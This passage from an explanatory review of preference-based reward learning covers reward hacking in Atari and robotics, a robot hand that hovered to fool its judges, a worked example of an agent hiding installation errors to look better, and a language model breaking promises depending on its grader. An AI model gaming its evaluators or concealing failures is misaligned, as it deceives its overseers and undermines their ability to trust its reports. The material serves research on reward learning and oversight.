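| +1 | 7.2 | 114 |
| +0.5 | 6.9 | 148 |
| +0.25 | 4.5 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 408 |
| −0.5 | 6.2 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 410 | 592 |
| −1 | 655 | 393 |

The row for 0 matches the learned reward in the example above, but these agents delayed serving rather than rallying endlessly. In this two-player version, the agent that just won a point must press a button to launch the next ball. Further play could only bring a penalty, so the agents did not press the button, and play resumed only when one of the training program's occasional random actions happened to press it.

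Very long rallies appeared only when winning a point was punished almost as heavily as losing one. When the reward for winning a point was −1, both agents sometimes moved to the top edge of the screen and hit the ball straight across to each other. The number of hits varied widely because only some exchanges settled into this pattern.

An agent whose reward ignores winning therefore doesn't always end up rallying. It has no reason to win, and may settle on any behaviour that avoids a miss. Which behaviour it settles on depends partly on the game and the opponent. The usual Atari opponent is a computer-controlled paddle that does not learn, so an agent that finds a shot the paddle reliably returns can presumably keep repeating it.

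The results also suggest that, in the 2017 failure, the reward model may instead have learned to punish any ball that leaves play, including one that gets past the opponent. Its training clips showed thousands of balls leaving play, nearly all of them bad for the agent. This explanation fits what Leike and colleagues wrote, that the agent had come to treat rallying as better than winning or losing a point.

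The reward for winning doesn't have to be exact. Tampuu and colleagues' agents hit the ball about as often per point with a reward of +0.5 as with +1. In *Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks* (2025), a simulated tennis agent received a large penalty for losing a point and only a moderate reward for winning one. It played long, defensive rallies but still won 98 per cent of its matches. Tennis differs from Pong in many ways, but the result shows that an agent can win under a lopsided reward as long as winning is still rewarded.

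### Why labels on later behaviour help

Christiano and colleagues attribute the failure to the "nonstationarity of the occupancy distribution", meaning that how often the agent encounters each situation changes as it learns. An untrained Pong agent mostly misses the ball. A better one spends much of its time in rallies, and a strong one often gets the ball past its opponent. Labels collected at the start cover only the first of these stages, so the reward model learns only part of the true reward.

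Later labels can teach the reward model to reward winning. Suppose the agent has learned to return most balls, wins half its points, and plays points that last 100 steps. About 94 of 500 new comparisons would then pair a win with a clip in which no point ends, compared with only about 35 of the original 5,000. In each new pair, the oracle prefers the win, but the incomplete reward model scores the clips equally, so training raises the learned reward for winning. If that reward reached +1, the winning agent in the earlier example would have a learned return of 19, and the rallying agent would still have 0.

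These labels have to arrive while the agent still wins some points. If it already rallies without interruption, no new clip will show a point won or lost, so the oracle will call every pair a tie and the labels will carry no information about the value of winning. This is an extreme case of the poor exploration that Ibarz and colleagues used demonstrations to overcome. The full method reduces this risk by collecting labels throughout training and giving the agent a small bonus for varying its actions.

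Collecting labels in advance can also work if the clips cover enough of the game. Yang and colleagues' agents played Pong well with comparisons of recorded play alone, although they also learned only from recordings, which gave them less opportunity to reach situations that the labels did not cover.

A related problem affects learned simulators of Pong. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied five systems in which an agent practises inside a learned simulator of the game, and the simulator keeps training on the agent's new experience. They then froze each finished simulator and trained a new agent inside it. In one system, the original agent averaged 19.7 in the real game, but the new agent averaged −9.6. In another, the original agent scored 18.7 and the new agent scored −21, the lowest possible.

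One possible reason is that the simulator only had to be accurate near the original agent's current behaviour. To test this, Lu and colleagues froze the simulators at different stages while the agents continued to learn. Two of the five agents clearly got worse, a third showed a weaker effect, a fourth did not get worse, and the fifth showed no consistent pattern. Out-of-date training data therefore explained only part of the problem. It may also explain only part of the Pong rally, since Christiano and colleagues did not test their explanation separately.

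### What nobody has measured

Christiano and colleagues wrote that the rally happened "sometimes" but gave no count. Three runs are too few to estimate the rate reliably anyway. If one had produced a rally, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would be about 1 to 91 per cent.

Reinforcement learning results also vary a great deal from run to run. Matthew Rahtz rebuilt the 2017 system and described the work in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018). When he repeated a successful run on a very simple task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, the same settings worked only one time in three.

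The researchers also did not publish what the reward model had learned. Leike and colleagues suggest that a reward model can predict too high a reward in situations on which it has no feedback. Tampuu and colleagues note that agents that play at random almost never hit the ball, so the reward model would have had little feedback on long rallies. The simple explanation is that the model gave no credit for winning. Under this one, it would also have given too much credit for rallying.

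This is plausible because Rahtz reports, in the notes to his published code, that his Pong reward model seemed to give a small positive reward each time the agent hit the ball, even though its labels followed the game score. That model received labels throughout training, and the agent learned to win. However, if a frozen model rewarded hits but not wins, a steady rally could earn more reward than even a flawless winning game, because each point won interrupts the hitting.

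A record of the predicted reward during play could distinguish between these explanations. If the reward model gives no weight to winning, the predicted reward should stay flat when the opponent misses. If it gives a penalty whenever the ball leaves play, the predicted reward should drop at that moment. If it rewards hits, the predicted reward should rise each time the agent returns the ball. OpenAI released animations showing the predicted reward for agents trained with the full method, and the Pong agent in them appeared to anticipate rewards. The published accounts of the rallying agent include no such record.

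Neither of two later rebuilds of the method repeated the experiment with early labels only. Rahtz collected synthetic labels throughout training, and his Pong agent learned to beat the computer every time. *DIY RLHF*, a teaching version from the software consultancy AE Studio, collects labels in rounds, using the latest agent to produce each new set of clips. Instead of rallying endlessly, its Pong agent got stuck guarding the bottom half of the screen and lost the point whenever the ball came through the top half. AE Studio thought more training would probably fix this but did not try it.

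A proper count using 30 runs with only early labels would have cost about $150 in computing. Rahtz estimated in 2018 that one Pong run took ten hours and cost about $5.

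## What happens when a new agent is trained on a finished reward model?

Researchers test a finished reward model by relearning, which means freezing the model and training a new agent on it from scratch. Sometimes the new agent learns the task. In other cases it earns a high learned reward while its true score collapses, even though the original agent played well. These failures are surprising because a finished model has labels from all of training. It should be a much better guide than the reward model of the Pong agent that rallied endlessly, which was fitted only to a beginner's play.

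### The frozen-model experiment

For each of their nine Atari games, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the most successful full-length run, froze it, and trained a new agent on it for 50 million steps, the same length as the original run.

The new agent seemed likely to outperform the original because it had the finished reward model from the beginning, while the original learned from a reward that was crude at first and changed every 100,000 steps. Choosing the best run also favoured the frozen model. Yet the new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained in the usual way, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the predicted return rose during training while the game score fell sharply.

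The collapse was reward hacking. A synthetic oracle had made the comparisons, so human error was not the cause, and the agent was collecting more and more of the learned reward, so it had not failed to learn. Pong was not among the games where performance collapsed, so a frozen reward model does not always fail. Which behaviour the labels cover seems to matter.

### Near misses

Ibarz and colleagues published videos of the three failures. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list that the researcher Victoria Krakovna began compiling in 2018, describes what happens in them and credits the entries to Jan Leike, one of the paper's authors:

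- **Hero.** The player flies through a mine and shoots the creatures in the way. The agent fires shots that barely miss a spider, and the reward model scores them as if they were going to hit.
- **Montezuma's Revenge.** The player explores an underground temple and has to collect a key. The agent makes a move that looks as if it will end with the key in hand, collects the learned reward for it, and does not take the key.
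- **Private Eye.** The player is a detective. The agent performs actions that seem to lead to the capture of a suspect, but no capture follows.

Krakovna explained in *Specification gaming examples in AI* that she wanted behaviours that were clearly hacks, not just poor solutions. These three qualify because the agent steadily improved at earning the learned reward.

### Rewards that come a moment too soon

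Ibarz and colleagues attribute the exploits to the timing of the learned reward. They summed the learned reward and the true reward over stretches of 25 steps (1.7 seconds) and 1,000 steps (a little over a minute). In most games the two sums matched well over the long stretches and less closely over the short ones. They concluded that an agent can hack such a reward model in games where it can exploit a badly timed reward.

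The labels do little to correct the timing, because most clips that include either the early reward or the event itself include both. Suppose taking the key is worth one point, and the reward model awards the point five steps early, when the explorer jumps towards it. Of the 30 possible 25-step clips that include the jump, the grab or both, 20 include both, and for those the model's total is exactly right. For 1,000-step stretches, 995 of the 1,005 include both, so the error almost disappears.

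The model's input makes it even harder to time rewards precisely. It receives only the last four observations, about a quarter of a second of play, and not the agent's action. If the original agent nearly always completed the jump, a model that rewards the jump would predict the oracle's answers almost as well as one that rewards the grab.

A new agent can jump towards the key without taking it. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that it needs 20 steps to jump, fall short and go back. In 1,000 steps it can do this 50 times, for a learned return of 50 and a true return of 0. An agent that takes the key earns one point of both learned and true reward, but only once, because the key is then gone. A small timing error in the learned reward can therefore become a large one when the agent finds a way to repeat it.

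The comparison of totals could not have revealed this problem, because it used gameplay from agents that had already trained successfully. In Hero, the clearest case, the learned reward closely matched the game score over 1,000 steps, but the new agent still learned to shoot just wide of the spider.

Timing may not be the only cause. Ibarz and colleagues had added these three games to the test set because they are hard to explore. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, points are so rare that many pairs of clips contain none, and the oracle labels those pairs as ties. Comparisons also convey little about the size of a reward. The experiment did not separate these causes, but a further test could add labelled near misses to the training data and check whether the exploits disappear.

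### How the original agent avoided the same trap

The original agent ended its training with the same reward model, flaws included, and still played well. One difference is that it never trained on any one version of the model for long. If it had started jumping short of the key, clips of those jumps would have entered the pool, and the oracle would have declared a tie between a failed jump and an uneventful clip, since the agent scores no points in either. The reward model would have predicted a clear preference for the jump, so training it on the tie would have lowered the reward for jumping.

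Late in a run, the labelling schedule supplied only about five new pairs per 100,000 steps, but a behaviour that took up much of the agent's time would still soon have appeared among them. Ibarz and colleagues sometimes saw the score fall temporarily as the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained errors. They found persistent reward hacking only after labelling had stopped.

The original agent therefore learned from a long series of reward models. The last one only had to give useful rewards for behaviour close to what the agent was already doing. A new agent starts from different behaviour and trains only on that last model.

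### More practice, better runners, worse reward models

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) devoted a whole paper, *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, to relearning, which earlier studies had covered in a short section. They call the original agent the sampler, because it supplies the clips, and the new agent the relearner.

McKinney and colleagues ran their main experiment on Half-Cheetah, the simulated two-legged robot, whose true reward is forward speed minus a penalty for large motor commands. Each reward-learning run used 2,000 synthetic comparisons of 50-step clips, collected in 50 rounds of 40. They varied how long the original agent trained between rounds. With a total budget of 1 million steps, it trained for 20,000 steps per round, and with 8 million, it trained for 160,000. They completed ten runs for each budget, then froze each reward model and trained five new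 agents on it, for a total of 50 new agents per budget.

With more practice, the original agents performed better, but new agents trained on the resulting reward models performed worse. The new agents did worst with the reward models from the best original runners.

McKinney and colleagues looked for an explanation in the clips. In a run with the largest budget, nearly all the clips showed behaviour with a high true reward, while the clips from a run with the smallest budget were spread more evenly from bad to good. They suggest that a reward model trained on the first kind of data overfits to good running and has too little information about poor movement, or about the transition from poor to good, to guide an agent that starts at random.

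Suppose the robot needs about a million steps to learn to run well. With the smaller budget, the 2,000 comparisons are spread over the whole learning period. With the larger budget, the robot runs well after about six rounds, so only about 250 comparisons show it learning and the other 1,750 show it already running well. Those 1,750 labels help the model tell a good stride from a slightly better one, which the original agent needs at that stage, but they give the model little information about a robot that has just fallen on its back.

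This remains a hypothesis, because McKinney and colleagues did not change the mix of clips while holding everything else fixed. In a small grid world, where the agent had to cross from one corner to another, extra practice did not noticeably harm the new agents. They still reached the goal, even though the learned reward drifted away from the true one after about 400,000 steps. The drift was measured with EPIC, a standard measure of the distance between reward functions that ignores differences that do not affect the best policy.

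The two experiments used different methods to train their new agents, which may help explain the contrast. The new Half-Cheetah agents learned by trial and error. In the grid world, McKinney and colleagues directly calculated a near-optimal policy for the learned reward. A reward that guides agents poorly early in training can ruin trial-and-error learning, but it may not affect a directly calculated policy if its highest values are in the right place.

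The published learning curves for Half-Cheetah show only the true return, so they don't establish whether the failure was reward hacking. If the learned return was high, the new agents were hacking the reward, as in Hero, but if it was also low, they had failed to find behaviour that the reward model scored highly.

### Spurious rewards in unvisited places

In a second grid world, called "stay inside", the reward model's highest values are in the wrong place. A wall with a gap two cells wide divides the 20 × 20 grid into an inside half and an outside half, and the agent earns its reward by staying inside. The original agents mostly did so, so the clips showed little of the outside.

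Each cell has its own input to the reward network. If a cell appears in no clip, training on the comparisons never adjusts the weights attached to its input, so its reward depends largely on the network's random initial weights. Some of these rewards are high by chance. When one of them exceeds every reward inside, the best policy under the learned reward is to walk out through the gap to that cell and stay there.

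With a single reward network, some new agents did much better than their originals, and almost as many did much worse, with a true return near zero. McKinney and colleagues then averaged an ensemble of five networks, where the 2017 team had used three. Across 20 runs with the ensemble, every new agent did at least as well as its original. The ensemble made almost no difference to the original agents, so testing only those agents would not have shown the benefit of using five networks instead of one.

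Averaging works here because the five networks rarely make the same accidental error. Suppose one network's rewards for 200 unvisited cells are scattered around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and an inside cell earns 2. The largest of the 200 values is typically about 2.7, which is enough to draw the agent outside. If the errors are independent, averaging five networks divides the standard deviation by √5, and the largest value falls to about 1.2, so the agent does better to stay inside.

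Averaging several reward networks may be less effective against near misses in Atari. Ibarz and colleagues used a single reward network, so their experiment didn't test this. But the labels left the timing of the reward uncertain, so several networks fitted to the same labels could all reward the jump too early.

A more thorough optimiser can also expose an error in the reward model that a weaker one would miss. An original agent that rarely goes outside may never come across a spurious reward there, but a direct calculation considers every cell and finds the highest reward wherever it is.

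McKinney and colleagues warn that their environments and true rewards are simple, and that the Atari failures may have other causes. They add that five networks and shorter practice may not help in larger systems.

### Later tests

Two later studies had better results with relearning. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) tested a reward network that also learns to predict how the agent's actions change its situation, and compared it with PEBBLE-style reward learning on two simulated walking tasks. New agents trained on the frozen dynamics-aware models did better than those trained on the PEBBLE-style ones.

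New agents had mixed results compared with the original agents, which had trained alongside the reward model. On the two-legged walker, new agents usually did slightly worse, which Metcalf and colleagues interpreted as a sign of overfitting. On the four-legged robot, new agents trained on the improved models sometimes did better than the originals, while those trained on the standard models did worse, equally well or better, depending on the number of labels. Even where new agents did worse, the reward models did not fail outright as in Hero.

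Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, ran a relearning test in response to McKinney and colleagues. Their method starts with a flawed hand-written reward, learns a correction from comparisons, and adds it to the original reward. One task is choosing insulin doses for a simulated diabetes patient, where the hand-written reward puts too much weight on the cost of treatment. Others include setting lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic and steering a fleet of self-driving cars through motorway traffic. Synthetic judges compared whole trajectories instead of clips.

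In all three tasks, new agents trained on the repaired reward came close to the best achievable performance. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then trained them for longer than the original agents. Performance improved further in the pandemic task and stayed high in the traffic task, but eventually deteriorated in the insulin task. They advise anyone who reuses a repaired reward to train the new agent for the same number of steps as the agent that helped produce the reward.

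That advice implies that a reward model can pass a relearning test but fail a longer one. The insulin model was good enough for a new agent with a different random start, but not for an agent that optimised it much harder.

The hand-written part may explain why these rewards transferred so well. A formula gives some sensible guidance everywhere, even in situations that no comparison covers, and the learned part only has to correct the formula's mistakes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also paired each trajectory from the current agent with one from a fixed reference policy, which kept more than one kind of behaviour in the data. But they ran the relearning test only on repaired rewards, so it doesn't show how a reward learned entirely from comparisons would have done in the same tasks.

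### A reward, or only a policy?

McKinney and colleagues argue that if a method's reward model cannot train a new agent, the method has not really learned a reward function. At most, it has used comparisons to learn a policy, with the reward model as a training aid. That may be all a user wants, since someone who needs a robot to run in one particular simulator can keep the trained policy and discard the reward model.

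Other uses depend on the reward model itself, such as training a larger network, switching to a better learning algorithm, or moving to a new environment. Separating the goal from the behaviour is much less useful if the learned goal works only for one agent. Someone who inspected the final Montezuma's Revenge reward model to find out what the goal was would conclude that it was jumping towards the key, although the original agent did not do this.

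One can object that relearning is too strict a test. The results of Christiano and colleagues do not depend on reusing the reward model. A reward suited to the agent's current stage may also train it faster than one that covers every stage equally well. On this view, the Half-Cheetah reward models from the longest runs succeeded, since they produced the best runners.

The objection is a fair defence of the trained agent, but the agent's good performance is poor evidence that the reward model records what the judge wanted. In the Half-Cheetah experiment, the agent's performance and the reward model's quality even moved in opposite directions. A user can reasonably skip the relearning test only if they plan to keep the policy and not reuse the reward model.

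The test needs a control, however, because reinforcement learning results vary so much from run to run that a single failed relearning run could be bad luck. Metcalf and colleagues also trained agents on the true reward, which shows how well the learning algorithm can do with the correct reward. McKinney and colleagues trained five new agents on each reward model, which makes it easier to tell a bad model from an unlucky run.

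## How can an agent exploit the person who judges it?

An agent can exploit its judge when she consistently prefers something other than the intended goal. She may be unable to see what happened, or she may favour behaviour that only looks promising. The reward model can then fit her labels well and still be wrong about the goal, and new labels repeat the error. By contrast, in the failures with frozen Atari reward models, the synthetic oracle never misjudged a clip, so more labels could have corrected the reward model.

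### The hand in front of the ball

In 2017, OpenAI reported training a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, with people judging video clips of its attempts. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball.

A camera image records the direction of each object but not its distance. Suppose the ball is one metre from the camera and the hand is 80 centimetres away on the same line of sight. The hand covers the ball much as a grasping hand would. The hand looks 25 per cent larger than it would at the ball's distance, but a judge who doesn't know how large it should look can't tell. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising machine-learning results, blame the single camera angle. A second camera at the side would have shown the gap.

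Hovering is also much easier than grasping. If the judge cannot tell the two apart, the reward model learns to score them equally. If an agent succeeds at grasping three times in ten but can hover every time, it then gets over three times as much learned reward by hovering.

A reward model given the exact positions of the hand and the ball would have had the same problem, because the labels did not distinguish the two behaviours. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) therefore classifies the hand as a case of faulty human feedback, and poor generalisation by the reward model as a separate cause of failure.

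OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help the judges estimate depth. Fixed marks generally help because a viewer can compare the hand's size and position with them. OpenAI wrote that the lines dealt with the problem, but the evidence is a short passage and an animation in a blog post. The post shows that the failure can happen, but it gives no number of runs or labels and no success rate before or after the change, so readers can't tell how often the failure happens or how well the lines worked.

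### What the Atari judges rewarded

The Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues give more detail on how human judges can mislead an agent. Their contractors, like those in 2017, were told to judge only the outcome visible in each clip. The reward models trained on the contractors' labels did not match the game score in Pong, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge.

In Pong and Breakout, the judges cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. If the reward model gives +1 for a hit and −0.3 for losing the ball, an agent that lets a difficult ball go and hits the easy one after the restart earns 0.7, even though it gives away a point in Pong. Ibarz and colleagues found that dropping the ball was sometimes worthwhile for this reason. The short clips may have contributed, since a 1.7-second clip can show the easy hit without the miss before it.

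In Montezuma's Revenge, the judges penalized deaths, though the game score does not, and the agent became passive. Suppose reaching the key earns 1, dying loses 1, and a beginner reaches the key in one attempt out of ten and dies in the other nine. An attempt is then worth 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average, so the agent does better by standing still, which earns 0. Without the penalty, the same attempt is worth +0.1. The judges presumably wanted the agent to explore carefully, so it probably failed by their standards as well.

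Some differences between the reward model and the game score did little harm. In Q\*bert, the reward model trained on human feedback missed fine distinctions, such as whether the character had covered one tile or two, but over 1,000 steps it matched the score well.

The judges also tried to encourage exploration by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere new. Ibarz and colleagues found that this produced "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour. For example, suppose each step towards a ladder earns 0.1 and each step away earns nothing. An agent that walks back and forth for 1,000 steps collects 50 without ever climbing. If each step away earned −0.1, the total would be zero and walking back and forth would no longer be rewarded. More generally, Krakovna and colleagues point out that rewards for intermediate progress can change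 which policy is best unless they are "potential-based", which means, roughly, that they cancel out whenever the agent returns to where it started.

People may not naturally give feedback that cancels in this way. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal by a short route without crossing certain squares. The researchers had scripted the dog to walk badly, passably or well in the first two rounds, depending on the group, and to take the same passable route for every group in the third. Participants rated each step from −50 to 50. The first step of the third round received an average of 9.8 from those who had seen the bad dog, −18.3 from those who had seen the passable dog and −10.8 from those who had seen the good dog.

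People therefore praised a step when it was an improvement and criticised the same step when it was not. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* reports two further experiments in which people used feedback to comment on actions, not as a quantity for the learner to maximise. A trainer who praises progress expects the learner to move on, but a reinforcement learner may find a way to earn the praise again.

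Both studies used ratings. Comparisons avoid part of the problem because the judge applies the same standard to both clips in a pair. But her standard can still change during training, and Ibarz and colleagues kept every label from the beginning. An early preference for walking towards the ladder could therefore stay in the training data long after the agent had learned to reach it.

It is hard to say how much the judges' preferences mattered in the Atari experiment, partly because Ibarz and colleagues had only one human-labelled run per game in which to compare learned and true rewards. The contractors also labelled clips only about every six hours, or every 1.2 million steps, while the synthetic oracle labelled them every 100,000 steps. An agent with human judges thus had more time to repeat bad behaviour before it was corrected. Judges' attempts at shaping can also help, as they probably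 did in Beamrider.

### Random mistakes and consistent ones

The contractors also made plain mistakes, at a rate of 5 to 10 per cent. To measure the effect of such mistakes separately, Ibarz and colleagues made the synthetic oracle give wrong answers at various rates. Error rates similar to the contractors' did little harm in most games but considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge.

If a judge gives the wrong answer in a random tenth of cases, a clip that should always win still gets 90 per cent of the labels, and an even match stays at 50 per cent. The better clip wins more often than it loses as long as the error rate is below one half. Random mistakes weaken the evidence, but more labels can make up for that.

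Montezuma's Revenge is more sensitive to the judge's mistakes because points are rare. Suppose 2 per cent of 6,800 pairs contain a reward, and the judge mistakenly picks a winner in a tenth of the uneventful pairs. The reward model then has 136 informative comparisons and about 666 arbitrary ones. The arbitrary choices don't consistently favour any behaviour, but a neural network can memorise some of them.

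If the judge makes a consistent mistake, such as always preferring a hit to a point, her labels all push the learned reward in the same direction, and collecting more of them makes the model more confident. Testing the model on held-back labels does not expose the problem, because those labels contain the same preference. The reward therefore keeps favouring the wrong behaviour, which the agent can practise for millions of steps. Random errors rarely last that long while labelling continues, because the judge's next few answers about the same behaviour will probably be correct.

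### Judges who see only part of the situation

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, developed a mathematical theory of judges with limited information. Their judge sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and tends to prefer the behaviour with the higher expected return under that belief. A standard reward model assumes that she saw everything. Given enough comparisons, it learns how good each behaviour looks to her, and the agent maximises that. For any policy:

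apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

In one example, an agent installs software while the judge reads only the log. It first installs a graphics driver, which earns a reward of 1, and then tries to install CUDA, a package for programming graphics chips. The total reward is 11 if this succeeds and −4 if it visibly fails. The agent can also suppress error messages, but a hidden failure is worth −5 because the judge dislikes concealment.

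Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. An agent that shows its errors has a true value of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5, and its apparent value is the same. An agent that hides its errors has a true value of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.0, but when its installation fails, the log contains nothing about CUDA. If the judge thinks it equally likely that the agent never tried, which is worth 1, and that it hid a failure, which is worth −5, she values this log at −2, which is better than the −4 for a visible failure. Hiding errors therefore has an apparent value of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5, so training selects it. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, meaning that the policy looks better than the alternative and the judge overestimates its value by more. Honest logging would look better only if she believed that a log with no mention of CUDA hides a failure with a probability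 above five-sixths.

The other failure, overjustification, occurs when the agent gives up real value to avoid being underrated. In this example, it installs Python, worth 1, and then tries to install NumPy, a library for numerical work, again with a 50 per cent chance of success. The total is 0 if it fails and 6 if it succeeds, or 5 if it succeeds and also prints a long log that the judge would rather not read. If NumPy installs quietly, the log shows no trace of it, so a sceptical judge may assume that the agent never tried. The table shows how her trust affects the result.

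| Judge's belief | Policy | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA: a silent log hides a failure half the time | Install and show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| | Install and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| NumPy: silence means success 10% of the time | Install quietly | 3.0 | 0.75 |
| | Install and print a long log | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| NumPy: silence means success 90% of the time | Install quietly | 3.0 | 2.75 |
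| | Never try to install | 1.0 | 5.5 |

The agent produces the long log if the judge is sceptical, but if the judge is trusting, the agent skips the installation and still receives credit for it, which is another case of deceptive inflation.

Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur if the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best. The theorem assumes that each situation always produces the same observation. By the equation above, if a policy has a lower true value than the best one but a higher apparent value, the judge must overestimate it more or underestimate it less. The robot hand is a clear case of deceptive inflation. If the white lines worked, they did so by making hovering look different from grasping.

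A system that knew the judge's beliefs could interpret her labels better. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) gives the example of a judge who praises a hovering robot hand because she believes it has grasped the ball. The system should treat her praise as praise for grasping.

Lang and colleagues tried this in four versions of the installation tasks, using a simulated judge whose beliefs they knew exactly. The standard method chose a worse policy in all four, while the method that accounted for beliefs found the best policy in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed in the CUDA case described above. A successful installation there produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so how the judge values the two separately cannot be inferred from any comparison.

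Outside such small examples, it is hard to know what the judge believes. Lang and Forré suggest describing her beliefs by features, such as "the ball is in the hand", and using large pretrained models to supply those features. Their paper is theoretical, and they do not test the proposal.

The theory also assumes that the judge interprets what she sees in a fixed way. Lang and colleagues note that a perfect reasoner who knew the agent's policy would estimate its value correctly on average. Real judges fall between these two extremes, and one who has caught the hand hovering will probably look for the gap next time.

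### Is it deception?

Descriptions of the robot hand often use the language of deceit. OpenAI wrote that agents can "trick the evaluators", Krakovna and colleagues wrote that the hand "learned to fool" its judge, and Dharna and colleagues wrote that optimisation can "deceptively shape" what a person sees. But in the same collection, Dharna and colleagues stress that agents that farmed points in the dungeon game NetHack did not know that anyone disapproved.

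Lang and colleagues defend the term "deception" with a definition from philosophy that does not mention intent. It defines deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" for some purpose other than the truth. The robot hand meets this definition. The false belief also explains the hand's behaviour, because hovering earned reward only as long as judges mistook it for grasping. Biologists similarly call an insect's colouring deceptive without supposing that the insect has a plan.

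Others reserve the word "deception" for agents that intend to mislead, and Lang and colleagues cite work that builds intention into the definition. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the hand had any model of the camera or of the person watching. It moved to a place that had earned reward. If someone moved the camera after training, the hand would presumably keep hovering in the old place, in plain view of the judge, whereas an agent trying to mislead her would move with the camera. Some language models adjust their behaviour to what they believe about their graders. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) reports that a model late in its reinforcement learning broke an explicit promise in 9 per cent of cases when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and much more often when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task.

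It is therefore fair to say that the hand deceived the judge, but that description is a poor basis for predicting how the hand would behave in a new situation. Improving the judge's view should be enough to stop an agent like the hand, but it may not stop one that can work out what the new view leaves hidden.

### When the judge is a vision-language model

Researchers increasingly use vision-language models, which take images and text as input, to judge robots in place of people. These models make consistent mistakes too. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a video in which a robot held a toy monkey above a towel without clearly placing it there. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, Google DeepMind's 2025 robotics model, scored the attempt 5 out of 5. The same model gave only 2 to a robot that opened a drawer as required. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) describes a robot that had to put an onion in a pot but moved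 an egg instead. Four vision-language judges scored it 4, 5, 5 and 5, when the correct score was 1. These are selected examples, so they do not show how common such errors are.

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a robot trained with such a judge. The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and its reward came from Robometer, a vision-language reward model trained on comparisons of robot trajectories. In simulation, training with Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points. The rate of failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's record of success raised the success rate by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, a change within the margin of error.

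Luo and colleagues then tested the policies on a real robot arm, with 120 trials for each row of this table:

| Policy | Opened the right drawer | Failed and opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on the simulator's record of success | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The last two rows differ by 14.2 points in wrong-drawer failures, with a 95 per cent interval from about 4 to 25. The exact size of the difference is uncertain, but its direction agrees with the simulations.

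Robometer had all the visual information it needed, unlike the people watching the robot hand, but it failed to connect the instruction to the right object. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the problem. In attempts by the untrained policy, a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 85 per cent of the time, but most failures were easy to recognise because the robot achieved very little. When compared only with wrong-drawer failures, a success scored higher just 54 per cent of the time, little better than chance.

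Robometer did not have to prefer the wrong drawer for training to make the error more common. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for moving far from the starting policy, and in that case the ideal result has a simple form:

new frequency ∝ old frequency × exp(score / β)

Here β sets how strongly the penalty restrains the policy. Before training, successes made up 17.2 per cent of attempts and averaged a score of 0.64. Wrong-drawer failures made up 14.1 per cent and averaged 0.61, and the remaining failures averaged about 0.18. As a rough illustration, if every attempt gets the average score of its group and β is 0.5, successes rise to 30 per cent and wrong-drawer failures to 23 per cent, while the remaining failures become less common. The measured rates after training were about 27 per cent for successes and 25 per cent for wrong-drawer failures.

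Researchers can check a judge before training by collecting attempts from the initial policy and seeing whether a particular kind of failure scores above the average of the attempts it could replace. Luo and colleagues' predictions held in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of these predictions in advance. In one block-stacking task, they predicted that the robot would stack the wrong cube more often, and the rate rose from 20 to 69 per cent. In two other arrangements of the cubes, they predicted no increase, and the error disappeared.

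The check requires someone to think of the failure beforehand and label it in the initial attempts. For the wrong-object error, Luo and colleagues also found a fix that needs no labels. After each simulated attempt, they returned every object that the instruction did not name to its starting position, rendered the images again and had Robometer score the new images, in which opening the wrong drawer looked like doing nothing. On the real arm, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 per cent of trials, compared with 24.2 per cent for the original Robometer policies, and the two groups succeeded about equally often. The training has to take place in a simulator, where software can put the objects back.

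## Why can a reward model that predicts preferences accurately still lead an agent astray?

Researchers usually measure a reward model's accuracy on comparisons it has not seen, as the share in which it gives the higher total reward to the behaviour the judge preferred. A model can score 97 per cent on this test and still train an agent that nearly always fails. The test comparisons show the same kinds of behaviour as the training data, but reinforcement learning pushes the agent towards whatever behaviour the reward model scores highest, which may be rare in that data or missing from it. The vision-language judge that rewarded opening the wrong drawer had also done well on an ordinary accuracy test.

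### Three robots that failed after an accurate test

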